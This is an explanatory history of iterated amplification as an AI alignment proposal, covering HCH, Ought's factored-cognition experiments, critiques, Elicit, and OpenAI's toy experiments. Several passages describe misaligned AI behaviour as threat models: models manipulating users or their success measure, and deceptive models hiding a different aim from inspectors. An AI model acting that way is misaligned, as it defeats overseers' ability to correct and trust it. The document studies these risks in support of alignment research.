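# Why iterated amplification was scaled back, and what it left behind

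## What iterated amplification promised in 2018

Iterated amplification, also called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), is a proposed method for training AI systems to do work that no person can do or check unaided. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, devised it for AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that try to do what people want of them. A person answers hard questions with the help of many copies of a model, a new model learns to give those answers directly, and the cycle repeats with the better model as the helper. Around 2018 it was among the most prominent alignment proposals. By 2022 Christiano had moved to other work, as had OpenAI and the nonprofit Ought, the two organizations that tested the idea. Judging whether the plan was abandoned, failed or was absorbed requires a clear understanding of what it was.

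### Tasks that nobody can judge

A machine-learning model learns from a training signal, such as labels, scores or demonstrations, that marks some outputs as better than others. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorted tasks by where that signal can come from. In Go, a program can compute who won. For labeling images or driving a robot, a person can demonstrate the task or judge the attempt. A signal is harder to get for setting economic policy, securing a large computer network or doing research at the scientific frontier. The paper describes some of these tasks as "beyond human scale" because one person can neither perform them nor take in enough of the situation to judge an agent's performance.

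Waiting for results does not help much when they take years to arrive. If the task is to compare two designs for a city's transit system, the system's long-term health would eventually settle the question, but each data point would take about ten years. Engineers therefore tend to use a proxy, a quick measurement that correlates with what they want, such as user satisfaction. But a model that optimizes satisfaction ratings hard enough may learn to make the system look better than it is or to manipulate users. Christiano and his coauthors wanted a training signal that did not depend on a proxy, and proposed to build it from smaller judgments that people can make.

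### The loop, step by step

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) uses a notation in which H is a human, M is the current model, and Amp(M) is H answering a question with access to M. One round runs as follows.

1. H receives a question and picks out subquestions that would help to answer it.
2. Copies of M answer the subquestions, and H combines their answers into one. This is amplification.
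3. Engineers train a new model to predict, from the question alone, the answer that Amp(M) gave. This is distillation.
4. The new model replaces M as the helper, and the round begins again.

The human H and the helpers, which are copies of the model M, together form the overseer, Amp(M), which provides the training signal. At the start M answers at random, so Amp(M) does no better than H alone, and M first learns the simple answers that H can give without help. H can then use M's help to answer slightly harder questions, so the overseer stays a little ahead of the model as training continues.

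For the transit question, Christiano and colleagues suggested three subquestions: which design is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. The cost question divides into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city, and estimating construction costs involves finding comparable projects and asking how this one differs. When combining the answers, H also makes value judgments, such as how to weigh near-term costs against later ones and which risks are acceptable. Christiano and colleagues hoped that the model would learn these judgments along with the skill, without a separate statement of the goal.

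Without distillation, the method would take too much work to be practical. If the transit question is split into three parts, each part into three more, and so on through five levels, answering it takes 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 short consultations. At fifteen minutes each, a single answer takes 91 hours of work, and training requires a great many answers.

The loop never builds that whole tree. It starts with a model M₀ that has learned to answer as H would alone, so one call to M₀ stands for one consultation. Amp(M₀), which is H with three calls to M₀, stands for 1 + 3 × 1 = 4 consultations. M₁ learns to imitate Amp(M₀), so one call to M₁ stands for four consultations and Amp(M₁) stands for 1 + 3 × 4 = 13. The next three rounds reach 40, 121 and 364. In every round, a training answer takes one human consultation and three model calls. After the fifth distillation, a single call to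 M₅ should match the full tree if no distillation lost anything.

The training questions have to cover the subquestions that H will ask as well as the questions people care about, and the system's designer has to choose the mixture. Christiano and colleagues treated the decomposition as a way to produce training data, and the finished model does not keep it. The model may reach the same answers by quite different means, including shortcuts that don't split up the problem. The researchers counted this as an advantage, since solving the pieces independently is often inefficient, but it also means that the model does not necessarily follow the steps H approved.

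### HCH and factored cognition

HCH, which stands for "humans consulting HCH", is Christiano's name for the ideal that the loop approaches. In HCH, a person has a machine that answers any subquestion exactly as that person would if they also had the machine. This is equivalent to a person consulting copies of themselves, who consult further copies, without end. Hubinger describes HCH as the fixed point of amplification, a model M for which M and Amp(M) give the same answers, so another round would change nothing. No actual training run reaches this limit, because it assumes infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. HCH is useful in arguments about whether the loop could work. If an endless tree of careful people would give dangerous advice, or would be unable to solve the problems that matter, then the loop would produce a dangerous or weak system even if it were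 carried out flawlessly.

Factored cognition is the hypothesis that hard thinking can be done through many small tasks, each by someone who sees little of the whole. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces it with a thought experiment. A person has fifteen minutes and a computer to answer a question, and can hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, who each have fifteen subjective minutes and 100 assistants of their own. Two levels of this make 10,101 workers and about 2,500 hours of thought, though no one works for more than fifteen minutes. The hypothesis implies that such a crowd, if well organized, could describe a field theory in which supersymmetry is spontaneously broken, even if no member had ever heard of the subject. They would do it by writing down explicitly what a physicist spends years learning and keeps in their head. Ought also wanted short sessions because a model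 can learn to imitate a record of people taking explicit actions in narrow contexts.

### Three assumptions

The plan depended on three claims, and a person could accept any one of them while rejecting the others.

Iterated amplification relied most visibly on decomposition. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which publicly announced the method, assumed that a person can identify clear smaller components of a piece of the task and can do very small instances of the task directly. To defend a network, for example, a person might consider attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two could interact. One of the smallest subtasks would be checking whether a single line of a log file looks suspicious.

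Christiano and colleagues argued that the copies need not collaborate efficiently. If ten copies working together do only 10 percent better than one, their joint answer is still a useful target. The copies can work one after another on tasks that are hard to do in parallel, and they have no office politics to manage. Human organizations outperform individuals despite both problems.

This is a good argument that one round can help, but a weaker one that rounds will keep helping until the model reaches the hardest questions, because each gain could be smaller than the last. Hubinger suggested that the process might stall on problems that can be solved only by flashes of intuition. If trees of people cannot reproduce those flashes, the trained system will not solve the problems either. Errors are another difficulty. If each of the 364 consultations had an independent 1 percent chance of going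 wrong, and any error spoiled the result, the tree would be right less than 3 percent of the time. A workable decomposition therefore has to include checking, which takes more consultations.

The second assumption is that distillation preserves the overseer's good intentions. The reasoning resembles a proof by induction. The first overseer is a well-meaning human. A team of that human and well-meaning helpers should also mean well, and a model that faithfully imitates the team should inherit its good intentions and can safely serve as the next helper. The argument could fail because training selects a model whose answers match the team's on the training questions, and such a model could be pursuing a different aim that shows itself only later. Hubinger calls this problem inner alignment, as distinct from outer alignment, which concerns whether the training objective itself is good.

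As one remedy, he considered having Amp(M) regularly inspect M for deception, using tools that reveal a model's internal workings. The inspector would be at least as strong as anything M was trained to imitate. But M might become stronger than its targets by compressing them cleverly, and a deceptive model might hide its deception even from a stronger inspector.

The remaining assumption is competitiveness, meaning that the method yields systems about as capable and as cheap as those the unsafe alternative produces. If safe systems lagged well behind, developers would still have a reason to build their rivals. Hubinger separated the cost of training from the usefulness of the finished product, and a method can fail on either count. Christiano cared about competitiveness more than many of his colleagues did. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an August 2019 interview, he called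 it "a key desideratum" and contrasted his view with that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that he thought was more willing to settle for an AI that does one thing safely.

These demands conflict because imitating people closely, in small steps that can each be inspected, makes good intentions easier to preserve but makes it harder to keep up with a system that is free to find its own methods.

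### Debate and recursive reward modeling

Two related proposals addressed the same gap. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a weaker judge decides, often after examining one disputed point. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, described it on the podcast AXRP (2021) as "pretty closely related" to iterated amplification. In both methods, AI systems help a person with relevant subquestions. In amplification, as Christiano and colleagues explained, an independent copy of the model answers each subquestion and has no side to defend. In debate, the answers come from a debater that is rewarded in training for defending a particular conclusion, and the judge relies on the opponent to expose a bad answer. Debate can also require much less work from the judge. For the five-level question above,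 the debaters can follow their disagreement down one branch, through six questions instead of 364.

Recursive reward modeling trains a system on human evaluations of its results, with earlier AI systems helping the humans to evaluate. The overseer only has to recognize a good result, whereas in the loop described above it has to produce an answer for the model to copy. The system may therefore use methods that no overseer would have thought of. The drawback is that a group of weaker helpers must control a stronger system.

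Iterated amplification was never sharply separate from reward learning. Christiano and colleagues used plain imitation in their experiments but suspected that many important applications would instead involve learning a reward function from the amplified overseer and training the model to maximize it. In 2019 Christiano told AI Impacts that he normally pictured distillation that way. The choice affects the safety argument because a model that copies a careful team is less likely to surprise it than a model that searches for whatever the team will score highly.

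### Why the agenda drew hope, and who worked on it

Part of iterated amplification's appeal was that a similar method had already worked in Go. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017, chose its moves by a slow search that consulted a neural network many times, and then trained the network to predict what the search would choose. This process, amplification followed by distillation, reached superhuman play without studying human games. On 19 October, Christiano observed in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) that researchers could build a candidate solution directly into this architecture and get empirical feedback immediately. A commenter replied that making the distillation step safe looked like the hardest part of the approach.

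AlphaGo Zero's success was evidence that a model can improve by imitating an amplified version of itself, but its search optimized Go's external score. Iterated amplification has no such score; a good result is defined only by how the human, H, divides questions and combines answers. OpenAI's first experiments did not test whether human judgment can replace the score, because they used a hand-written program in the role of H, on five toy algorithmic tasks. OpenAI said the idea was in its "very early stages".

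The plan also gave a more general reason for hope because it applied to machine learning as companies were already practicing it. Christiano was optimistic by the standards of his field. He told AI Impacts that he saw at least a one-in-three chance of solving the alignment problem on paper in advance. He also thought that even if iterated amplification was not the answer, work on it would probably help with subproblems that mattered elsewhere. Researchers at MIRI disagreed. By Christiano's account, they thought he had only moved the core difficulty around without resolving it. He replied that nobody had yet shown him that such a core existed, and conceded that he had not stated his own case clearly enough.

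The argument drew discussion on the forum LessWrong. Its index of posts, *Iterated Amplification*, lists a long critique from May 2018 by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky, with 54 comments, and a Q&A on Christiano's agenda from July, with 74. Two years later, Hubinger named amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling as "major contenders", and five of the eleven proposals in his survey had amplification in their titles.

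Far fewer people worked on iterated amplification than this attention suggests. The OpenAI paper had three authors, one of whom, Buck Shlegeris, had left the company by the time it appeared. Ought studied whether people can decompose hard problems at all. At the end of the year, Ought (2018) reported that it had hired one research engineer in November and was working with two contractors on software and experiments. It had received grants of $225,000 over two years and a further $10,000, and had no active machine-learning project. After its first exploratory sessions with volunteers, its tentative view was that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

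### What "scaled back" can mean

So few people worked on iterated amplification that two or three of them changing jobs could have left nobody working on it, even if no one had found the method unsound. Records of staff, grants and discontinued projects therefore show how much work was done, but not why it stopped.

If proponents instead lost belief in iterated amplification, we should find evidence in what they wrote and in the results that gave them reason to doubt it, and their doubts should be about a particular assumption. Someone who concludes that people cannot break down hard questions has no use for the plan, however well distillation works. But a proponent who decides that the method works up to some limit may keep using it below that limit and look for another method beyond it.

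Absorption would mean that the work continues under other names. It is the hardest of these to establish because Christiano never expected the method to keep its original form. In the 2019 interview, he doubted that the eventual algorithm would look anything like the pseudocode people could write then, so the method could change form without having failed. A loose resemblance is not enough to show that it survived, since AlphaGo Zero had already combined a slow process with a fast imitator without relying on human oversight. Iterated amplification differed in taking its signal from human judgment, strengthened by the model's own help, on questions for which no external score exists.

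## Ought's experiments with people and its change into Elicit, 2018 to 2026

Ought set out to test decomposition, the assumption that people can break a hard question into parts small enough to answer. It used people as the helpers because no model of the time could read a subquestion, decide whether to split it further, and write an answer that a stranger could use. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes two attempts to train GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released that year, to do the splitting. One system split questions such as "Which of Ernest Rutherford's schools is the youngest?", sent the pieces to Google, and combined the results. It answered about 30 percent correctly. The other learned to break up numerical estimates. To estimate how many cells a tiny frog has, for instance, it would divide the frog's volume by the volume of one of its cells. Its steps matched a person's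 steps 15 percent of the time, and only after Ought had put the training examples into a rigid format.

People were a reasonable substitute for the plan's models, which were supposed to imitate people. If a group could answer hard questions in small, separate pieces, its work would be worth training a model to copy. A model that faithfully copied an unsuccessful group would have the same trouble as the group. The experiments left out distillation, so they did not test whether training preserves good intentions.

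Isolation set these experiments apart from ordinary teamwork. A helper in iterated amplification may see only its own subquestion, while members of a team usually know what the project is for. As of July 2018, Ought had run only informal sessions in which one user did the whole breakdown and therefore remembered the other branches (Ought, 2018). It planned sessions with about five people to find out how much harder the work became when nobody could rely on that memory.

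### Relays and trees

The first experiment was a relay for programmers, based on an idea of Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote OpenAI's paper. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes the experiment, which ran from September to November 2018. The players worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems require both a mathematical insight and working code. One simple problem is to count the ways to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The first player received the problem, a shared document for notes and a code editor. After ten minutes that player left, and a new one took over the notes and the code. The relay ended when a player computed the right answer, which the website could confirm.

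In all, 103 programmers volunteered. They started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours and solved four.

The relays had little time for each problem, so the result is less clearly a failure than it sounds. Forty-eight hours over 40 problems is an average of 72 minutes each, and Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one of their players working alone would need between 20 and 90 minutes. The average relay therefore had about as much time in total as one competent person needs, with little left for reading other people's notes. Participants also varied in skill, and Ought acknowledged in its December 2018 report that some could not have solved the problems alone, which made it hard to attribute a relay's failure to decomposition.

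The individual chains are more informative than the total. On a problem called Prize Strings, players built quickly on each other's work and reached the correct answer in three turns. Thirteen attempts at another problem produced an answer that was wrong by only 0.00000001. The longest chain, with 41 players, failed at least partly because of one faulty line of code. The program was too long for anyone to find the fault in ten minutes.

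One participant later recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading it. They made the most progress when an earlier player had left a task that required no knowledge of the rest, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. So people could do self-contained tasks in ten minutes, but creating those tasks was hard because it required someone to understand the whole problem.

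Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is "probably less efficient" than one person at these problems. They had not run a controlled comparison. In the comments on the post, Goldhaber said he could not tell whether the problems, the teams or the software were at fault, and that he did not think there was much to conclude about factored cognition.

Ought's other experiment that autumn came closer to the structure of iterated amplification. Participants used Mosaic, a web application in which each question has its own workspace and a user can create subquestions for others to answer. In two months Ought held seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organizations. In all but one session, they worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Each participant saw one workspace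 at a time and generally had 90 seconds to contribute.

The groups solved only a few of the questions they tried. Ought estimated that a question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when split up, which was longer than a session lasted. It expected participants to become reliable with more practice and time, but also suspected that these questions did not yet involve the hard part of factored cognition.

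The result is too weak to count for or against the hypothesis. Ought did learn from it that the time limit was a poor way to enforce isolation, because it made people frantic. In later experiments, Ought instead limited how much each person could read. It also introduced "oracles", participants with full information who answered the subquestions that everyone agreed were easy, so that the others could spend their time on the doubtful ones.

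### From producing answers to judging them

In March 2019 Ought switched from what it called factored generation, in which people produced answers in pieces, to factored evaluation, in which they judged finished answers in pieces. For example, instead of listing all the nouns in a sentence, a participant might choose the better of two proposed lists.

Ought gave several reasons for the change. Where experts or trained models can already produce good answers, it makes sense to use them and check the results. Checking is often easier than doing, as with a completed Sudoku. Evaluations also suit machine learning better than demonstrations when a model cannot imitate people exactly, because they show which of two imperfect attempts is worse and can serve as a reward.

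The remaining reason was the closest Ought came to reporting a negative result. After a few experiments, the team had found that producing answers to any interesting question by decomposition required extremely large trees. The team could have had oracles fill in most of a tree and let an adversary choose which parts to expand, but it noted that this was already close to factored evaluation.

The switch meant that the experiments tested a different version of Christiano's plan. Small groups would supply the reward for a model that had found its answers in some other way, instead of writing answers for the model to copy. By 2019, Christiano usually pictured distillation this way. The switch also brought Ought's work close to debate.

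The new experiments used a game about record reviews from Pitchfork, a music magazine. A judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters, so never the whole review. Two experts who had read the whole review each offered an answer. One expert was honest, and the other tried to get the judge to accept a plausible but wrong answer. The judge could ask up to six further questions. Each question went to a new judge, who also received one honest and one malicious answer and could ask more questions, until some judge felt able to choose without asking any. The experts could argue freely, but they could not misquote the review or misstate where a quotation came from.

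More than 60 people took part, working a combined 150-plus hours a week. Ought had hoped that good ways of questioning would emerge as participants tried to win. Some did, but many of the strategies exploited the game's particular rules or the habits of Pitchfork reviewers, and would not have worked on other questions. Christiano and William Saunders, a researcher at Ought, suggested that the judge should always start by asking the experts how to decide between the answers, and then follow that procedure. Ought considered none of the strategies sufficient by itself.

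Splitting up the judging did not keep the trees small either. In the worst case, 22 participants worked through 195 assignments on 42 subquestions for more than two months without deciding the original question. Ought then changed the rules so that the two experts agreed on a single branch to explore and conceded the rest, much as debaters do. In October 2019, Ought said it had not yet shown that factored evaluation worked reliably even for record reviews. From then on, its own staff would design the strategies and test them on one layer of a tree at a time.

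### Forty-nine claim trees

That decision led to the most careful of Ought's experiments. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) replaced the open-ended game with short arguments prepared in advance. An Ought employee, acting as the expert, read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, such as that the film takes a progressive view of gender relations. The expert then built the best case for the claim from quotations and intermediate claims. A second expert chose quotations to rebut each step.

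Ought prepared three versions of every argument, and no judge read the review itself. At depth 0, a judge saw only the claim. At depth 1, the judge also saw up to 200 characters of supporting quotation and 200 of rebuttal. At depth 2, the argument had an average of 4.2 steps, and different judges evaluated each step where possible. Some judges decided whether the quotations supported an intermediate claim, while others assumed that the intermediate claims were true and decided whether the main claim followed.

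At least four people rated each step by estimating the probability that its claim was true. Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed. The analysis covers 2,722 ratings of 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones.

Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance, as intended. When asked to guess, they correctly judged 20 of the 51 claims that Ought had originally prepared. To compare the three versions, Ought searched for the scoring rule that accepted the most true claims, requiring that more than 80 percent of accepted claims be true.

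| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone (depth 0) | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Claim and quotations (depth 1) | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Argument in several steps (depth 2) | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Someone who rejected every claim would have scored 51 percent, so the arguments did help. But iterated amplification needs bigger trees to do better than smaller ones, so the more relevant comparison is between depth 1 and depth 2. Judges at depth 2 accepted one more true claim and one fewer false claim than judges at depth 1. Ought said its data did not show whether the two depths differed significantly. Judges of the main claim at depth 2 also had somewhat more text to read than those at depth 1, which would have favored the deeper trees.

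Even the 69 percent depended on a scoring rule that Ought chose after seeing the data. At depth 2, the rule in effect let the most skeptical judge decide, and a step failed if that judge put the probability below 23 percent. Ought also tried a less extreme rule, which passed a step if the 25th percentile of the judges' ratings was above 50 percent. That rule accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones, so it got 28 of 49 right. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and on average they leaned toward believing what they read, even when the expert had made it up.

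One pattern in the ratings is harder to attribute to the choice of rule. Judges who saw only fragments could sometimes find the faulty step in a bad argument. They rated at least one step below 25 percent in nine of the arguments for false claims, but in only one of the arguments for true claims.

The mistakes are the most instructive part of the report. In one review, Ebert called a film's activists "rich kids" and "brats", and the false claim was that they were high-school students. He meant immature adults, as various remarks elsewhere made clear, including one that a character had graduated from college. Ought wrote the general problem in terms of probability. For a false claim S, a short quotation q and the full text t, many of these arguments had

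P(S | q) > 0.6 but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

The claim looks likely from the quotation but very unlikely from the whole text. A 200-character rebuttal could not shift the judge's estimate that far when the evidence against the claim was scattered across a 5,000-character review.

Other false claims passed because the judges overlooked missing evidence. One said that the reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world despite a ban in China. The supporting steps established that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading, but he was glad because of its artistic treatment of history. The judges did not notice the gap, and the second expert could not point it out because rebuttals had to be quotations, which cannot show that evidence is absent. Overlooked gaps like this contributed to eight of the nine false claims that passed.

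Some of these faults look easy to repair. Ought proposed letting the second expert explain an objection in words, checking the claims more carefully, and making the trees larger, but it had not tried any of these changes. It also said its results were hard to generalize because its own staff had written claims to suit trees of this size, the instructions had changed during the experiment, and some judges had seen more than one step of the same argument.

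If one failed step is enough to reject an argument, judges are more likely to reject true claims when trees are larger. Judges accepted 42 percent of true claims over an average of 4.2 steps, which is consistent with passing each sound step about 81 percent of the time, if the steps are treated as independent. Ought hoped eventually to use trees of depth 5. With the same branching, such a tree would have around 150 steps, and judges would have to pass each sound step 99.4 percent of the time to keep accepting 42 percent of true claims. Having more people rate each step would reduce careless errors, but not errors that depend on evidence none of them can see.

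### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, attacked the whole line of work in 2022, in what he described as an uncharitable rant that gave his intuitions rather than his considered opinion. He thought the outcome of Ought's experiments had been obvious beforehand, because companies and governments have long divided mental work among well-meaning people, with a great deal of money at stake, and they do it badly. He saw HCH as an infinite bureaucracy and thought nobody should expect good judgment from one. He argued that most people in a bureaucracy want to help, but there are never enough people who can coordinate the parts or define them so that they fit together.

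Wentworth gave the everyday example of a business owner and a lawyer drawing up a contract. The owner knows what the business needs, and the lawyer knows the law. He expected that an owner who also knew the law would write a much better contract than the two could together, even though people have been trying for centuries to make such collaboration work. He added that for alignment, most of the problems that matter would have to divide neatly, not just some tasks such as production-line work.

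He also cited the relay. A participant had told him that the notes were nearly useless, that players kept repeating work, and that eventually one person would ignore the notes and solve the problem in a single turn. Wentworth said that this basically matched the published account. The participant's description fits the ten-page documents and the 41-player failure, but not Prize Strings, where each player used what the previous player had left.

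Commenters disputed Wentworth's comparison with human institutions. Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these discussions who was also skeptical of HCH, pointed out that nearly all economic theories of why organizations waste effort assume that their members want different things, while copies of one person trying to answer one question have no such conflict. Wentworth replied that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. In his view, the main difficulty is finding out what other people know and how much a request will burden them, which people can't learn from good intentions alone.

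Wentworth also thought that an enormous tree could go wrong without any bad intent. Someone far down might ignore the assigned subquestion and send back a message saying that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message were persuasive, people would pass it upward whether or not it was correct. A tree with exponentially many workers would produce many such messages, and the top would receive the ones people were most likely to repeat.

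Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, gave a different reason for hope. A company has to teach its procedures to every employee, so elaborate procedures are expensive. When every helper is a copy of one model, the designers can work out a very elaborate procedure once and every copy can use it. Wentworth accepted this point but replied that if the plan depended on it, its proponents should make it their main focus and test it with people immediately.

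Participants in Ought's experiments were inventing the procedure while they tried to follow it. In 2018 they never settled on shared norms even on basic matters such as whether to return unused time, and in 2019 Ought concluded that good strategies would need a few people working on them full-time. The participants' failures are therefore weak evidence about copies that have already mastered a procedure, though the effort needed to find such a procedure is itself evidence.

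Shah had also predicted the result of the relay before anyone played it. For one of the harder puzzles, he expected ten-minute turns to make the work more than 50 times slower, so a solution would take over 250 hours and 1,500 players. All the relays together lasted 48 hours. He would have been considerably more optimistic about 30-minute turns.

Another defender of the research made the same point about Ought's more ambitious goals, such as having people who had never read a textbook solve its hardest exercise. Small groups of hurried people were unlikely to manage that unaided, and Ought had discussed early on reusing earlier answers and automating parts of the tree. By this account, Ought chose tasks on which success would have supported a strong argument for safety, but failure would not show that factored cognition was impossible.

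The defense is fair to Ought, but it leaves the hypothesis with very little support. In Ought's original thought experiment, 10,101 workers spent about 2,500 hours on a single question, while its seven Mosaic sessions together used about 50 hours. No affordable experiment with people could have reached the scale to which the hypothesis's boldest claim applies. A small experiment could still have shown the trend, with accuracy rising as trees grew from one layer to two, or the overhead of splitting a task falling as a team gained practice. The claim trees came closest to measuring the first of these but could not detect it, and Ought never reported measuring the second.

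Ought's experiments show that dividing even an easy reading task took a lot of effort, that errors persisted as work passed from person to person, and that some evidence disappears when a text is cut into pieces. Wentworth was right to expect these problems, but they do not show that factored cognition fails. His stronger conclusion, that HCH is hopeless, rests much more on his view of human organizations than on Ought's data.

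### Forecasting, then a research assistant

Ought did not stop for lack of money. In January 2020, the month of the claim-tree report, the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,593,333 to Ought. Open Philanthropy's *Ought* (2020) identifies factored cognition as the research the foundation considered relevant to AI risk. Ought later announced that it had raised $3.8 million in donations.

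The next research post on Ought's list of updates introduced a new focus, judgmental forecasting, in which people estimate the probability of future events by reasoning about them instead of fitting a statistical model. Building tools for forecasters still matched Ought's stated aim of making AI useful for questions that have no quick test of success, but it did not test whether isolated people can solve a problem together, as the earlier experiments had. When Goldhaber and Evans published the relay results in July 2020, they said Ought had decided not to continue that work for the time being.

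People who had followed the research had to guess what this meant. A reader later asked, under the LessWrong post where Evans had announced the claim-tree results, whether anyone knew what had happened and what it implied for alignment plans based on factored cognition.

Ought's next project was Elicit, a research assistant built on language models. It responds to a user's question by finding academic papers, extracting information from them and summarizing their findings. Before the spring of 2022, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that Elicit seemed impressive but its connection to alignment was unclear. One of Ought's co-founders replied that it was the natural continuation of the experiments with people, and that language models could now do the individual tasks. Elicit divided a scientific question into tasks such as suggesting subquestions, finding relevant papers, answering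 a subquestion from a paper's abstract and combining the answers. Over time, AI assistants would do more of the dividing too.

The co-founder also argued that the product itself would make the world safer. AI was improving fastest at goals that are easy to measure, such as clicks and profits, and a tool that helped people reason about policy or research would keep those activities from falling behind.

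Ought stated its position most fully in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an essay published on 5 April 2022 by its co-founders, Andreas Stuhlmüller, who was chief executive, and Jungwon Byun. They placed machine-learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, developers build a system from steps that people can understand, and supervise those steps. At the other, they train the whole system to produce good results and let it find its own methods. Most systems lie in between.

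Stuhlmüller and Byun argued for the first kind partly because it can be used where results are missing or years away, as with a long-range forecast, a policy decision or a piece of theoretical research. Developers can't train on results in these cases, but they can still ask whether each step of the reasoning is sound. Stuhlmüller and Byun also thought the first kind was safer, because a powerful system trained on a measure of success may learn to manipulate the measure, and one that works through steps people have approved has less room to do so. They considered the choice urgent because an industry that has built its most capable systems around results will find it hard to go back.

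Little of this was new to Ought. In its 2018 talk on factored cognition, Stuhlmüller had already contrasted training based only on inputs and outputs with training that supervises the thinking in between. He said a system trained the second way could do harm only through a series of steps that people had endorsed. This was no guarantee of safety, but it seemed a better place to start. The essay's argument is therefore good evidence for the co-founders' account that their aim had not changed.

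The method had changed more than the aim. In iterated amplification, distillation replaces the tree of subquestions with a model that may take its own shortcuts, but a process-based system has to keep using its steps so that people can keep inspecting them. Elicit continued the decomposition, but the co-founder's description of it did not include training a new model on the combined answers and repeating the cycle, which was supposed to make decomposition powerful.

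Language models also weakened the assurance that approved steps were meant to provide. A language model answers subquestions in place of the people in Ought's experiments, and developers train it end to end rather than building it from approved steps. People can read what passes between the steps but not how the model carries out any one of them. The approach also has to be competitive. The co-founder argued for decomposition on the condition that it could scale as well as end-to-end training, and presented Elicit as a test of whether it could.

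Elicit was not well designed to settle that question. In *AMA Ought*, a 2022 question-and-answer session, the team explained that users could mark answers as right or wrong, contractors evaluated the system, and staff used it for their own research. These methods can show whether Elicit is accurate enough to be helpful, but not whether splitting a question improves its answers. Testing that would require a comparison with a model that receives the same question whole. Ought studied the effect of splitting questions more directly in later experiments with language models.

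Outsiders disagreed about what Ought had done. According to one summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ought changed direction roughly twice, from research on factored cognition to forecasting tools and then to a research assistant. Wentworth, by contrast, thought that Ought was still trying to rescue factored cognition with better interfaces and some machine learning, when it should have admitted its mistake and moved on. A participant in the question-and-answer session asked whether anyone was still researching the idea apart from its implementation in Elicit.

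The co-founders' account is right about decomposition, which they kept using and defending after they stopped testing it with people. Ought's published results were inconclusive and its leaders never said they had stopped believing in decomposition, so the evidence doesn't support the claim that Ought abandoned a failed idea. But "continuation" understates the change, because Ought had set out to learn whether accuracy improves as trees grow deeper, and it turned to building products without having answered that question.

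In 2023 Elicit separated from Ought and became a public benefit corporation, a company that commits itself to a social purpose as well as to profit. GreaterWrong's *Ought*, an index of posts about the organization, still described Ought at the end of 2024 as a nonprofit working on factored cognition. As a research assistant for scientists, Elicit instead had to find the right papers and report them correctly, and a version that did this in one step would serve them as well as one that used ten.

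## OpenAI's training experiments and the success of human feedback, 2018 to 2024

Ought studied whether people can divide hard questions, and OpenAI studied whether a model can learn from the results. In 2018, Christiano and colleagues ran toy experiments in which a hand-written program took the person's place. They tested whether a model that never sees the right answer to a hard question can still learn to give it by imitating its own assisted attempts.

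### Five algorithmic tasks

In each of the five tasks, the model received a set of facts and answered questions about them. One task concerned a permutation σ, a rule that sends each of 64 items to one of the 64 without repeats. The model had to say where an item x would end up after k applications of σ, for k up to 63. In the other four tasks, it had to find the value of a variable in a chain of definitions, the sum of a function over all inputs that matched a pattern, the distance between two points in a network, and the label attached to a group of connected points.

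The program divided permutation questions by two rules, one for even numbers of applications and one for odd numbers:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

To apply σ thirteen times, the program queried the model to find where x would be after six applications and where that item would be after six more, then looked up the last application in the facts. It divided a question about six applications into two questions about three, which it could answer itself with three lookups each. The model therefore learned to handle two or three applications first, then four to seven, then eight to fifteen, and so on up to 63. The model's only outside information was the facts and the program's way of using them.

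These rules are no shortcut by themselves. Followed all the way down, they take thirteen lookups for thirteen applications. The saving comes from distillation.

In the full plan a person would divide the questions instead of a program, so the researchers tried to use the program as little as possible. They recorded some of its sessions and trained a second network to predict which subquestion it would produce next and how it would combine the answers. This imitator then generated the model's training answers, using the model's own answers to the subquestions. Those subanswers changed as the model improved, so the researchers had to record new sessions and update the imitator throughout training.

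Some of the programs also included checks. One program, which looked for the first step of a shortest route, got one candidate from the model and a second either from the model or by picking a neighboring point at random. It tested both against the facts and, if both were possible steps, used the model's estimates of distance to choose between them. Even a poor model could improve this way, since a random choice sometimes beat its own suggestion. The researchers had designed the check, so the model did not have to discover it.

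For comparison, the researchers also trained models directly on the correct answers. Amplification learned all five tasks and was at worst modestly slower. Direct training used tens of millions of correct answers, whereas amplification queried the program from 6,000 times for the chain of definitions to 24,000 times for the shortest path. Having people supply tens of millions of examples would be too expensive, but tens of thousands might be affordable, although Christiano and his coauthors expected realistic tasks to need many more than their toy ones did.

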